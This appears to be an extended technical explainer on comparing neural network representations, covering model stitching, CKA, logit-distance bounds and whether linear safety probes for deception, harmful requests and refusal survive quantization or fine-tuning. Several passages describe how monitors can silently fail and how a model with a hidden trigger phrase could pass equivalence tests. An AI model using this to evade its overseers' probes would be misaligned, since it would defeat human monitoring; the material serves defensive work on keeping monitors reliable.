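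Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) argued in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* that stitching compares representations better than CKA does. When they joined image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds, accuracy fell by at most 3 points at any layer. The same was true when one network had learned its features without labels, even though CKA between those networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer. Activity that the receiving layers don't use lowers CKA, but the connector can discard it.

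The result of stitching also depends on which network supplies the early layers. Early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000, and layers from a wide network improved a narrow one but not vice versa. CKA could only have shown that the networks differed.

In one experiment, the first half of a network trained only to tell animals from objects worked as well in a ten-class network as that network's own first half. A small loss of accuracy when two models are joined near the input is therefore weak evidence that they do the same job.

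### Two ways to train the connector

Task-loss training adjusts the connector until the joined model gives the right answers, or the same answers as the receiver. Direct matching ignores the answers and makes the connector's output resemble the receiver's own activations, by minimising

average of ‖s(E(x)) − R(x)‖²,

where R(x) is the receiver's activation at the cut. For an affine connector this is ordinary linear regression, which has an exact solution.

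*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) compared direct matching with task-loss training on image classifiers trained from different seeds. In ResNet-20, a small classifier, task-loss training gave nearly perfect accuracy at most layers, and the worst join kept 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Direct matching did well at some layers and failed at others. Like CKA, it can miss a low-variance direction that the late layers depend on. Starting task-loss training from the direct match improved the joined model but moved its activations further from the receiver's.

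That freedom can also produce a misleading match. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined 16 small image classifiers in all 256 ordered pairs, at every combination of layers. A late layer of the sender could replace almost any earlier layer of the receiver, with accuracy near 90%, although they had expected each layer to be compatible only with layers at a similar depth. In these joined models, the sender had nearly finished processing the image before its output went through the receiver's middle layers, which normally receive less processed input.

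Hernandez and colleagues suggested two explanations. The late layers might retain everything the receiver needs, or the connector might be producing unrealistic activations that happen to trigger the right answer. To check, they measured how far the connector's output was from the receiver's usual activations, but the result was inconclusive.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found strong evidence for the second explanation. For each layer, they trained a detector to distinguish its normal activations from those caused by unrelated images. In most cases, the detector completely separated the output of task-trained connectors from normal activations, even when the joined model was highly accurate. When direct matching gave high accuracy, the activations looked normal.

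They also checked whether each method could recognise the same layer. First they joined a network to itself and asked which of its layers appeared most similar to a given one. Then they looked for the layer's counterpart in a network trained from another seed. The table shows how often each method picked the right layer in ResNet-18 and in ViT-Ti, a small transformer for images:

| Method | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Other seed, ResNet-18 | Other seed, ViT-Ti |
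|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching, task loss | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Stitching, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

With task-loss training, most of the transformer's layers appeared more similar to some other layer than to themselves. Direct matching avoids this absurd result, but it did barely better than chance at finding a layer's counterpart in another transformer. Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching partly because its results correlated well with probe accuracy on tests like Ding and colleagues' (rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.98). Those tests also involved large differences between layers.

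A failed join also does not prove that two layers differ. Csiszárik and colleagues point out that the measured accuracy is only a lower bound on what the best connector could achieve, because training may not find it. Balogh and Jelasity still accept a failure under task-loss training as evidence of a difference, because that method is so permissive. Starting training from the direct match makes a false failure less likely.

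### Joining networks that use different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained pairs of networks to rely on different cues in images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In the main set, each digit had its own colour, so either shape or colour was enough to identify it. They trained the receiver on images with random colours, which forced it to use shape, and a sender on images where only colour predicted the label.

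One network recognised digits and the other recognised colours, but both were over 98% accurate on the main set. When Smith and colleagues joined them using that set, the combination was more accurate than the receiver alone, whichever layer they cut, so the two networks matched by the usual standard.

The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour and joined it to a receiver trained only on grey digits. They trained and tested the connector only on colour patches. The joined model was 100% accurate at every cut, because the connector had learned to turn each colour into activations that the receiver classifies as a particular digit.

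They then tried larger networks and stranger senders:

| Sender | Receiver | Receiver alone | Joined model, best cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour patches | Grey digits | 99.0% | 100% |
| Random noise, clustered by class | ImageNet photographs | 76.1% | 100% |
| Ten classes of ImageNet photographs | Birdsong from ten species | 78.0% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet photographs | Photographs with misleading textures | 60.2% | 74.3% |
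| Photographs with misleading textures | ImageNet photographs | 76.1% | 49.2% |

The third column gives each receiver's accuracy on its own task, except for the misleading-texture receiver, where it is the accuracy on ordinary photographs.

In the birdsong test, the joined model beat the receiver only when the cut came just before the final classifier. At that point, the connector and the classifier together amount to a new linear classifier, so the test shows only that the sender separates its ten classes. The noise result is harder to dismiss because the joined model reached 96.6% with several of the receiver's blocks still after the cut, though it stayed below 5% at the two earliest cuts.

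Smith and colleagues attribute these successes to clustering. If the sender's activations form a separate cluster for each class, a connector can move each cluster to where the receiver represents that class. When the team spread the noise clusters out until they overlapped, accuracy fell. In another experiment, they joined a digit network to itself and trained the connector to make every 7 come out as an 8, every 8 as a 9, and so on. This worked, especially in the later layers.

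Most of these experiments train the connector on a task the receiver never learned, which is not normal practice. The first coloured-digit experiment follows normal practice and is the closest to the developer's situation, because it joins two models with nearly equal accuracy on the same data and trains the connector on that data.

### What a successful join proves

Almudévar and Ortega give stitching a precise meaning in terms of usable information, the information that a reader of limited power can extract. Let Z₁ be the sender's representation, Z₂ the receiver's, Y the correct answer and h₂ the receiver's late layers. Let CE be the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct answer. They prove that

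I_V(Z₂ → Y | Z₁) = max(0, min over s of CE(h₂(s(Z₁))) − CE(h₂(Z₂))).

The left side is the usable information about Y that Z₂ adds beyond what Z₁ provides. The permitted predictors, V, are the receiver's late layers, either alone or with one of the allowed connectors in front. Given only Z₁, the lowest loss they can achieve is that of the best joined model. Given Z₂ as well, they can also achieve the receiver's own loss. The left side is therefore the best joined model's loss minus the receiver's, or zero if the joined model's loss is already lower.

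If the receiver's loss is 0.30 nats and the best joined model's loss is 0.42, the sender lacks 0.12 nats of usable information that the receiver has. If the joined model's loss is instead 0.25, the sender lacks none of the receiver's usable information. The trained connector may not be the best possible one, so the measured gap tends to overstate how much information is missing.

The theorem is consistent with Smith and colleagues' results. On images where each digit has its own colour, the colour contains everything needed to predict the label. The sender has the information about Y, and the theorem doesn't specify which cue that information came from.

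A single join shows only whether one layer can replace another, and the reverse may not hold. In the earlier example of dogs and cats, the layer that preserves the breed can replace the one that preserves only the animal, but not the other way around. Almudévar and Ortega therefore train connectors in both directions, divide each joined model's accuracy by that of the model supplying its late layers, and report the lower ratio. On the breed task, the two ratios are 1 and 0.5, so the score is 0.5. Across 12,459 pairs of layers in image classifiers, they found that the two directions often gave very different results.

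Language models show the same asymmetry. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined models of different sizes from the same family and measured the loss per token on ordinary text:

| Sender | Receiver | Receiver's loss | Joined model's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | 2.77 | 3.08 | 0.31 |
| GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 small | 3.07 | 3.35 | 0.28 |
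| Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | 2.36 | 3.28 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-2 9B | Gemma-2 2B | 2.52 | 2.73 | 0.21 |

A gap of 0.92 nats means that the joined model typically gives the correct next token a probability about 2.5 times lower than the receiver does. A developer who tested only the larger Gemma model as a sender would see a gap of 0.21 and miss most of the difference. Chen and colleagues trained their connectors by direct matching, and training them on the loss instead might narrow all four gaps.

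Testing both directions doesn't solve the problem of different cues. When Smith and colleagues swapped the roles of the shape and colour networks, the joined model again beat its receiver at some layers, so each network's representation appeared to be better than the other's.

### How much the connector may change

The result also depends on which connectors the developer allows. If none are allowed, even two networks that differ only in the order of their units fail to match. The developer could instead retrain all the receiver's late layers, but Bansal and colleagues found that this can work well even if the sender is untrained. Rotations and affine maps fall between these extremes. Widening the set of allowed connectors can't raise the best achievable loss, so it can't make the layers look less similar. A claim that two layers match is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which connectors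 were allowed.

An affine connector is simple in form but can be large. Between two layers of 4,000 units, it has about 16 million weights. Researchers use two controls to find out how much of the result comes from the connector itself:

- They replace the sender with an untrained network. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes this as a measure of unwanted learning by the connector.
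- They join the receiver to itself. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses such joins to separate what a second model contributes from what the extra layer contributes.

Smith and colleagues found that joining their shape network to itself raised its accuracy, so the connector did more than translate. The untrained-network control wouldn't have revealed any problem with their other results, because the connector depends on inputs being cleanly clustered by class, and an untrained network usually doesn't cluster them that way.

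For a quantized copy, the developer can start without a connector, because the copy normally keeps the original's coordinates. If the compression method rotated the activations, the developer can undo that known rotation. Any penalty then comes from the compression, and there is no trained connector to hide it. A retrained model needs a trained connector, which could hide differences, so a pass is weaker evidence that the representations match.

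### Inputs that one model can't tell apart

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter test. It checks whether the receiver also treats as alike the inputs that the sender treats as alike:

1. Take a training image x. Start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's activations at the cut are almost the same as for x. Call the result x′.
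2. Run x′ through the receiver alone and record its output.
3. Train the connector so that the joined model gives this output for x′.
4. Test the joined model on ordinary images, and measure how closely its output probabilities agree with the receiver's.

The sender represents x and x′ almost identically, so the joined model must respond to both in nearly the same way. If the receiver also responds to x′ as it does to x, the connector learns the right response. If x′ is meaningless to the receiver, the connector learns a wrong response and fails on ordinary images. Training on the correct labels would hide this difference, because x′ keeps the label of x however the receiver responds to it.

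Athanasiadis and colleagues used one image classifier as the receiver and tried four senders: the receiver itself, a copy trained with another seed, a network trained mostly without labels, and a network trained on images in which a coloured pixel indicated the class. Ordinary stitching showed high agreement in the deep layers for all four. With the new test, agreement fell further the more the sender differed from the receiver, and for the coloured-pixel network it quickly dropped to chance. The test also showed differences between ordinary networks and networks trained to resist adversarial images, which had appeared similar in earlier stitching work.

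The stricter test may be too strict for some purposes. No ordinary user would send the images x′, so a low score may reflect differences that never matter in normal use. Those differences matter more for a model that people will attack, since attackers search for unusual inputs. Athanasiadis and colleagues studied only image classifiers, and adapting the method to language models would take some work because a developer can't adjust words by tiny amounts, as one can with pixels. Nikolaou and colleagues' result also implies that different prompts almost never have exactly the same representation, so the test would depend on how close two representations must be to count as the same.

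### Scoring the joined model on more than accuracy

Stitching uses a model's internal layers, but its result is usually a benchmark score, so it misses the same differences the benchmark does. The copy in the earlier example still encodes a request's length but no longer encodes whether the request is harmful. Suppose the developer joins the copy's early layers to the original's late layers and trains the connector on a benchmark with no harmful requests. The connector can pass on the length and always set the missing signal to its value for harmless requests. The joined model then does as well on the benchmark as the original, so the penalty is zero, but it also answers every harmful request.

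The remedy is to compare the joined model with the receiver on the behaviour that matters:

| What to measure | What it adds to the accuracy penalty |
|---|---|
| Churn between the joined model and the receiver | Finds changed answers even when gains and losses cancel |
| Distance between their output probabilities | Finds changes that leave the top answer in place, and works on any text without labels |
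| Share of requests refused by the receiver that the joined model answers | Tests whether the sender's early layers still supply what the receiver needs to refuse |

A better score can't make up for badly chosen test inputs, however. Athanasiadis and colleagues measured agreement in output probabilities, but the network that relied on coloured pixels still passed the ordinary stitching test. The inputs need to separate cues that usually occur together. For the coloured digits, a test could show a 7 on the background that normally goes with a 3. For refusals, it could include dangerous requests in polite, technical language and harmless ones with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

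The developer should also avoid training the connector to produce refusals. Telling harmful from harmless requests is a two-class problem, so a connector could succeed with any sender that separates the two groups, for whatever reason. Direct matching on a broad mixture of text, with the refusal prompts kept for testing, is safer but still carries some risk, because the receiver's activations also reflect whether a request is harmful.

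Joining a compressed copy to its original may be most useful for locating a fault. Suppose the copy refuses less often than the original. The developer can feed the copy's activations after layer 10, then 20, then 30 into the rest of the original and count refusals each time. If refusals stay normal up to layer 20 but fall at layer 30, the damage is probably in layers 21 to 30, and storing those layers at higher precision may repair it. If refusals stay normal at all three points, the fault is more likely to be in how the copy's late layers use the activations they receive, which the developer can check by joining the original's early layers to the copy's late ones.

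## When equal outputs guarantee equal representations

Similarity scores and stitching both require access to the models' activations. If equal outputs guaranteed equal representations, a developer could compare outputs instead. Such a guarantee exists for a broad class of models that includes language models, but it covers only the last layer and requires exactly the same output probabilities on every input. When the outputs are only close, the representations can still be very different.

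### The exact case

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, present the guarantee for models whose last step is a dot product. Such a model turns an input x into a final list of numbers f(x), the embedding. It also stores a list g(y), the unembedding, for every possible output y. The dot product f(x)·g(y) is the output's score, or logit, and the probability is

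p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all outputs y′. GPT-style language models have this form, as do many image classifiers.

Let a second model have embedding f′ and unembedding g′. If the two models give every output the same probability on every input, and a diversity condition holds, then there is an invertible matrix A such that

f(x) = A f′(x) for every input x.

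The two final representations are then linearly equivalent.

The proof compares each output y with a fixed reference output y₀. The logarithm of p(y|x)/p(y₀|x) is f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)), because the sum in the denominator cancels. Models with equal probabilities have equal log ratios, and enough log ratios determine the embedding once the unembeddings are known. Suppose the embeddings have two entries and two of the log ratios for some input are 1 and 2. If the first model's difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) are (1, 0) and (0, 1), its embedding must be (1, 2). If the second model's are (2, 0) and (1, 1), its embedding must be (0.5, 1.5). The matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 1) turns the second embedding into the first, and the same matrix works for every input because it depends only on the unembeddings.

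The diversity condition ensures enough independent equations. If embeddings have M entries, the model needs M outputs whose difference vectors point in independent directions, and M inputs whose embeddings also point in independent directions. This requires more possible outputs than entries. Language models usually meet this requirement easily. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and embeddings with on the order of a thousand entries. A yes-or-no classifier with a 500-unit final layer falls far short, because its outputs determine only one direction out of 500.

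The two models must also have the same list of outputs and use embeddings of the same length, but their earlier layers can have entirely different designs.

The proof applies to each input separately, so exact agreement on 1,000 prompts establishes the linear relation only for those prompts. A model with a hidden trigger phrase could satisfy f(x) = A f′(x) on every prompt in the test set and violate it on prompts that contain the trigger.

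When the guarantee applies, a linear probe that computes w·f(x) on the first model has an exact counterpart on the second, with weights Aᵀw. If a copy keeps the original's unembedding, A must be the identity, so the old probe works unchanged. Otherwise the developer has to convert the probe's weights. Distances and angles between embeddings can differ from one model to the other, so CKA can be well below 1 even when their outputs are identical. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) derives a similar result with an affine map and uses it to choose which kinds of probe to apply.

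None of this extends to earlier layers, because the proof relies on the known formula that connects the embedding to the output and does not use the structure of the layers that produce the embedding. Nielsen and colleagues describe the corresponding question for intermediate layers as an open problem.

### Close outputs, unrelated embeddings

Two separately trained models never have exactly equal probabilities, so a developer needs a version of the guarantee for models that are merely close. Nielsen and colleagues prove that no such version exists if closeness means a small KL divergence. They construct pairs of models as follows:

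1. Give every output an unembedding of the same length ρ, each pointing in a different direction.
2. Place each input's embedding closest in angle to the unembedding of its most likely output.
3. Build a second model by reassigning the directions among the outputs, and move each input's embedding along with its most likely output.
4. Increase ρ in both models.

A small example shows what happens. Suppose two image classifiers have four labels and embeddings with two entries. Every image's embedding has length 1 and points in its label's direction:

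| Label | Direction in model 1 | Direction in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Car | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Truck | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ship | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Horse | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |

A linear map always sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors. Cars and ships are opposite each other in model 1 but at right angles in model 2, so no linear map can turn one set of embeddings into the other.

The KL divergence between the two models is ρ(1 − e^−ρ)/(e^ρ + 2 + e^−ρ). This is 0.033 for ρ = 5 and 0.00045 for ρ = 10, although the embeddings are unchanged. At ρ = 10, both models give the right label a probability of 99.99% for every image, and they differ only on the unlikely labels. For a picture of a car, model 1 gives "horse" about 22,000 times the probability of "ship", and model 2 does the reverse. This difference adds little to the KL divergence, which weights each label by its probability,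 because neither model gives either label more than 0.005%.

The difference affects what a linear probe can detect. Suppose a developer wants a probe to detect whether the object usually carries freight, as trucks and ships do but cars and horses don't. In model 1, a straight line separates the two groups. In model 2, trucks and ships lie on opposite sides of the centre, as do cars and horses, so no linear probe can separate the two groups, however much data it has.

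Nielsen and colleagues raised ρ from 3 to 18 in a simulation. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average CCA correlation never rose above 0.001. Linearly equivalent embeddings would have an average correlation of 1.

By the same construction, if every input in a dataset has exactly one correct label, two classifiers can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect loss on it without being linearly equivalent. A near-perfect score therefore doesn't determine the final representation any better than a mediocre score does. The same problem can arise in language models wherever only a few next tokens are plausible.

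These results show that such models exist but do not show that training produces them. As evidence that it can, Nielsen and colleagues trained an image classifier twice on CIFAR-10, with embeddings of only two entries. The cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships in one run, and between cars and horses in the other. The test losses were almost equal (1.19 and 1.18), but the average CCA correlation was only 0.55. The two runs illustrate the mechanism well but are weak evidence for the theorem's exact claim, because the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, far from zero. Embeddings with two entries also force the ten classes into a ring, where each has only two neighbours. With hundreds of entries, every class can be close to all the classes it resembles. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

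### A distance that does give a guarantee

A distance that gives unlikely outputs their full weight can rule out such cases. Nielsen and colleagues define one as the largest discrepancy between the models' log-probabilities, rescaled by how much they vary. If this distance is at most ε, their measure of dissimilarity between the representations, which has a minimum of 0, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of entries in each embedding. The bound is informative only when it is below 1, which requires ε to be under 0.0005 for embeddings with 1,000 entries. Even the two CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for the bound to apply.

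A follow-up by largely the same team, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler distance. Let u(x) and u′(x) be the two models' lists of logits for input x, each shifted to average zero. The squared logit distance is

d² = average of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖².

In the example with four labels, d² is 2ρ², so it rises from 50 to 200 as ρ goes from 5 to 10, while the KL divergence falls. The paper proves that

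average CCA correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(Mμ),

where μ is the variance of the logits along the weakest of the M directions in which they vary. The guarantee is weak if the logits hardly vary in some direction, because a large change in that direction then has little effect on the outputs.

The paper also shows why a small KL divergence helps little in practice. If both models give every output a probability of at least τ, then d² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 100,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/100,000, so this factor is at least 53 million. Even with a KL divergence of 0.001, the upper bound on d² would be more than 50,000.

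The team tested what this means for distillation on artificial pictures of birds. The teacher learned to recognise 33 classes of bird, and also learned 33 attributes such as crest colour. Students then learned only from the teacher's outputs. One group minimised the KL divergence, as is usual, and two other groups minimised versions of the logit distance:

| Model | Accuracy on bird classes | Accuracy of linear probes for attributes | Average CCA correlation with teacher |
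|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student, logit distance (absolute) | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student, logit distance (squared) | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Guessing would get 3% of the attributes right. The usual student beat its teacher on the benchmark but lost almost all the information about the attributes that a linear probe could read. This is strong evidence against relying on equal accuracy when monitoring depends on probes.

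Two things limit what the size of the effect shows. The embeddings had only ten entries, and the teacher was deliberately trained to encode the attributes in them. The usual students also ended up further from the teacher in KL divergence than the other students, so some of their losses may come from less successful training rather than the choice of distance. Nielsen and colleagues haven't yet tested language models. They also point out that the probabilities of unlikely outputs may be mostly noise, in which case a student that copies them learns the noise too.

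Even so, a developer who has both models can calculate the logit distance with little extra computation, because it needs only the output probabilities the models already produce. If a compressed copy has a small KL divergence but a large logit distance, the developer should check its probes before relying on them.

### What determines the hidden layers

Equal outputs constrain representations inside the network even less. Braun and colleagues worked out exactly how much the hidden representation W₁x of a two-layer linear network can vary while the output W₂W₁x stays the same.

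The simplest such network has one unit per layer. If it computes 4x, the product of its two weights must be 4. The weights could be 1 and 4, 2 and 2, or 100 and 0.04, giving a hidden activation of 1, 2 or 100 for x = 1, so the outputs do not determine the hidden activation. But if training also minimizes the sum of the squared weights, the weights must be 2 and 2 or −2 and −2, which fixes the hidden activation apart from its sign.

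The same holds for larger networks. Braun and colleagues divide the solutions that fit the training data perfectly into four types, according to what else they minimise:

| What the solution minimises, besides the error | Hidden similarities between inputs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| The size of the overall map W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| The size of the hidden activations and of W₂ | Fixed by the training data |
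| The size of W₁ and of W₂ | Fixed by the training data |

In the last two rows, the hidden representations of two networks of the same type can differ only by a rotation or reflection, so their CKA would be 1. Networks of different types can compute the same function even when the similarities among their hidden representations differ.

Braun and colleagues then asked which practical advantages would push a network toward the last two types. Robustness to noise in the weights does, but good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs don't, because they depend only on the overall map. In the one-unit example, an error of 0.1 in the second weight changes the output by 0.2 if the hidden activation is 2, but by 10 if it is 100. The expected damage from weight noise grows with the size of the hidden activations and W₂, and the solutions in the third row of the table minimise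 it.

This may explain why separately trained networks often resemble each other. Many training methods favour small weights, which push networks toward solutions with fixed similarities. Braun and colleagues stress that this is a tendency of training rather than a general law, so a developer can't assume it without checking. The exact results also cover only linear networks. In a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits, the team inflated the hidden representation without changing the network's function. The inflated versions lost accuracy faster under weight noise, as the theory suggests.

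The freedom also distorts comparisons. When the team used linear regression to predict one linear network's hidden activations from another's, the result depended mainly on the networks' types of solution and much less on whether they computed the same function.

### Equal accuracy after different histories

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested whether ordinary training removes such differences. He trained pairs of small convolutional networks on MNIST's handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started with the same weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then received the same 10,000 training updates on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same order.

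Mutlu decided in advance to count two networks as matching in behaviour if both were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies were within 0.2 points of each other. Of 20 pairs, 16 met this criterion. When they did, the two networks in a pair still gave different answers on 3.06% of images on average, and their CKA, averaged over two layers, was 0.861 out of a maximum of 1.

More training didn't close the gap. Five pairs trained for 50,000 shared updates still had a CKA shortfall of 0.190 at the end. The shortfall was 0.162 in five matched pairs whose early training differed in image rotation instead of digits, so the effect doesn't depend on learning the digits in separate groups.

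After 10,000 updates, the two networks disagreed on 2.74% of images, which is close to the maximum possible. Their average error rates were 1.40% and 1.52%, so they could disagree on at most 2.92%. If Mutlu measured the error rates and the disagreement on the same images, the networks shared hardly any of their mistakes, and their equal accuracy was almost no help in predicting which images each would get wrong.

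The representations nevertheless held much the same information about the digits. Mutlu froze each network, trained a new linear probe on its last hidden layer, and compared the probes within each pair:

| Labelled examples per digit | Difference in probe accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 25 | 1.01 |
| 50 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 0.09 |

With 500 examples per digit, the probes passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.5 points. With 50, the networks that had learned the low digits first had a small but statistically significant advantage.

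Mutlu doesn't report how much two networks' representations differ when they learn the digits in the same order and only the seed differs. Without that comparison, the CKA shortfall shows that matched networks can differ internally but not how unusual the difference is. The networks are also tiny, and Mutlu doesn't claim that larger ones behave the same way.

### When the difference matters

A developer who only needs the right digit, and who would retrain any probe on thousands of labelled examples, can ignore the CKA shortfall in Mutlu's networks. The shortfall matters most to a developer who reuses an old probe. It matters less, but still matters, to one who has only a few dozen labelled examples, which is common in safety work because examples of the worst behaviour are scarce.

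Whether a probe still works also depends on which property it detects. Mutlu's probes tested for the digit, which both networks had learned to output, so it would be surprising if either had lost it. The attributes in the bird experiment were not part of the students' task, and they almost disappeared. A probe for deception or harmful intent is usually closer to the bird case, since a benchmark rarely requires the model to report either one. Equal accuracy and a successful probe for the benchmark's answers are therefore weak evidence that a probe for deception or harmful intent will still work.

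### Weight changes that preserve the function

The exact guarantee for the last layer requires equal outputs on all inputs. No amount of testing can establish this, but comparing the models' weights is one way to prove it.

Reordering a ReLU network's units, or rescaling them by positive factors, leaves its function unchanged if the next layer's weights compensate. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, studied networks with a single output, at least two units in each hidden layer, and layers that never get wider from input to output. They proved that every such design has at least one network whose function determines its weights except for reordering and rescaling, if we exclude a negligible set of degenerate networks.

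The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network's output is made of flat pieces that meet at folds, where a unit switches on or off. Folds from the first layer are straight, whereas folds from later layers bend where they cross earlier ones. In a suitable network, we can therefore use the bends to identify the first layer's folds, and the position of each of those folds gives a unit's weights up to scale. We can then remove the first layer and repeat the same steps on the remaining layers.

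If two such networks have equal outputs, every hidden layer must match up to reordering and rescaling, which is a much closer match than linear equivalence. This doesn't contradict the negative results above, because it assumes that both networks have the same plain ReLU design and exactly equal outputs.

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) extends the result to nearly all plain ReLU designs, including those whose layers get wider. The only requirement is that the input and each hidden layer have at least two units. But Grillo and Montúfar also found networks with no spare units whose weights can still change in further ways without changing the network's function. A developer therefore can't assume that a given network's function determines its weights.

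A tiny example from *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) shows how a comparison of weights can fail. Both of these networks compute 3·ReLU(x):

- ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x)
- 1.5·ReLU(x) + 0.75·ReLU(2x)

Multiplying each unit's incoming weight by its outgoing weight gives 1 and 2 for the first network, and 1.5 and 1.5 for the second. Reordering and rescaling never change these products, so neither operation can turn one network into the other. Both units switch on at x = 0, so their folds coincide and the output depends only on the sum of these products, which is 3 in both networks.

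If two networks' weights match after reordering and rescaling, the networks compute the same function on every input, but they may do so even if the weights don't match. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a way to determine whether the functions are equal for a restricted class of small networks. The method matches the first-layer folds, then checks whether any remaining difference in the biases leaves the function unchanged.

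### Checking every input by computer

A quantized copy is never exactly equal to its original, so the developer needs a proof that the outputs differ by less than some tolerance. A formal equivalence checker looks for such a proof in roughly this way:

1. Feed the same input to both networks and subtract their outputs.
2. Choose a range of inputs and the largest acceptable difference.
3. Calculate bounds on every unit's value over that range, and from these a bound on the difference in outputs.
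4. If the bound is small enough, the range passes. If not, split the range in two and repeat on each half.
5. Stop when every piece has passed, or when some input gives a difference above the tolerance.

Once a piece is small enough that no ReLU unit switches on or off within it, both networks are linear there, and the checker can calculate the largest difference exactly.

The bounds are much tighter if the checker tracks the difference between the networks instead of bounding each one separately. Suppose the original computes 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), the copy has 1.9 in place of 2, and x runs from 0 to 3. Bounding each term separately puts the original between −2 and 6 and the copy between −2 and 5.7, which allows a difference as large as 8. If the checker tracks the difference, the ReLU(x − 1) terms cancel and leave 0.1·ReLU(x), which is at most 0.3. This makes a lightly compressed copy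 easier to check than a retrained model, although the bounds still loosen with every layer.

No checker can be fast on every pair of networks unless there is also a fast way to solve the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether a logical formula can ever be true. Most computer scientists doubt there is, and every known method takes exponentially long in the worst case. The two problems are linked because, for any formula with true-or-false variables, we can build a modest ReLU network that outputs 1 when its inputs make the formula true, and outputs 0 everywhere if no such inputs exist. Checking whether this network is equivalent to one that always outputs 0 therefore settles whether the formula can be true. The checker's difficulty comes from the number of pieces, since 300 ReLU units can be switched on and off in up to 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations.

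Through 2025, published equivalence checks mostly covered networks with hundreds or thousands of units, over limited ranges of inputs. A language model with 32 billion weights has more than a million feed-forward units for every token it processes, and its attention layers are harder to bound than ReLU units. For now, a developer can realistically use a checker on small components, such as a classifier that screens requests before they reach the main model.

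For the main model, we can prove exact equality from knowledge of how the developer made the copy. If the only change was a rotation that the weights undo, the copy provably computes the same function as the original on every prompt, including prompts with a trigger phrase. The proof no longer applies if the developer also rounds the weights to 4 bits.

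## Comparing the internal features that safety work relies on

A linear probe computes the score w·x + b from a layer's activations x, so it depends on only one of the layer's thousands of directions. A change perpendicular to w doesn't affect the score, but a small change along w can flip the probe's classification. Similarity scores for a whole layer can miss such a change, as CKA did when the copy in the earlier example lost its signal for harmful requests. A developer who relies on a probe therefore needs to test the direction it uses.

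More developers now face this problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers first used probes to find out what information a layer contains, and later used them to monitor for deception and high-stakes conversations.

### Carrying a probe over

The simplest test has four steps:

1. Run the same labelled prompts through both models and record the activations at the probe's layer.
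2. Apply the old probe, with its old threshold, to both sets of activations.
3. Compare its errors prompt by prompt, as with benchmark answers.
4. Train a new probe on the new model and test it on prompts that neither probe has seen.

The last step helps to explain a failure:

| Old probe on the new model | New probe on the new model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The property is still readable along roughly the old direction |
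| Fails | Works | The property is still there, but its direction has moved |
| Fails | Fails | A linear probe can no longer read the property at this layer |

Duan (2026) ran this test in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, using two models with 2 and 7 billion weights. He trained probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and refusal, then applied them unchanged after various updates to the models. He measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

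| Update | Probes tested | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Low-rank fine-tuning of a 4-bit model | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The quantization result is good news for the developer with a 4-bit copy. When probes lost AUC after fine-tuning, the usual explanation was the one in the middle row of the first table. In 42 cases that Duan checked, retraining the probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. The risk also depended on which property the probe detected. Across all updates, AUC fell by 0.05 or more for 57% of the probes for personal information and 8% of those for refusal.

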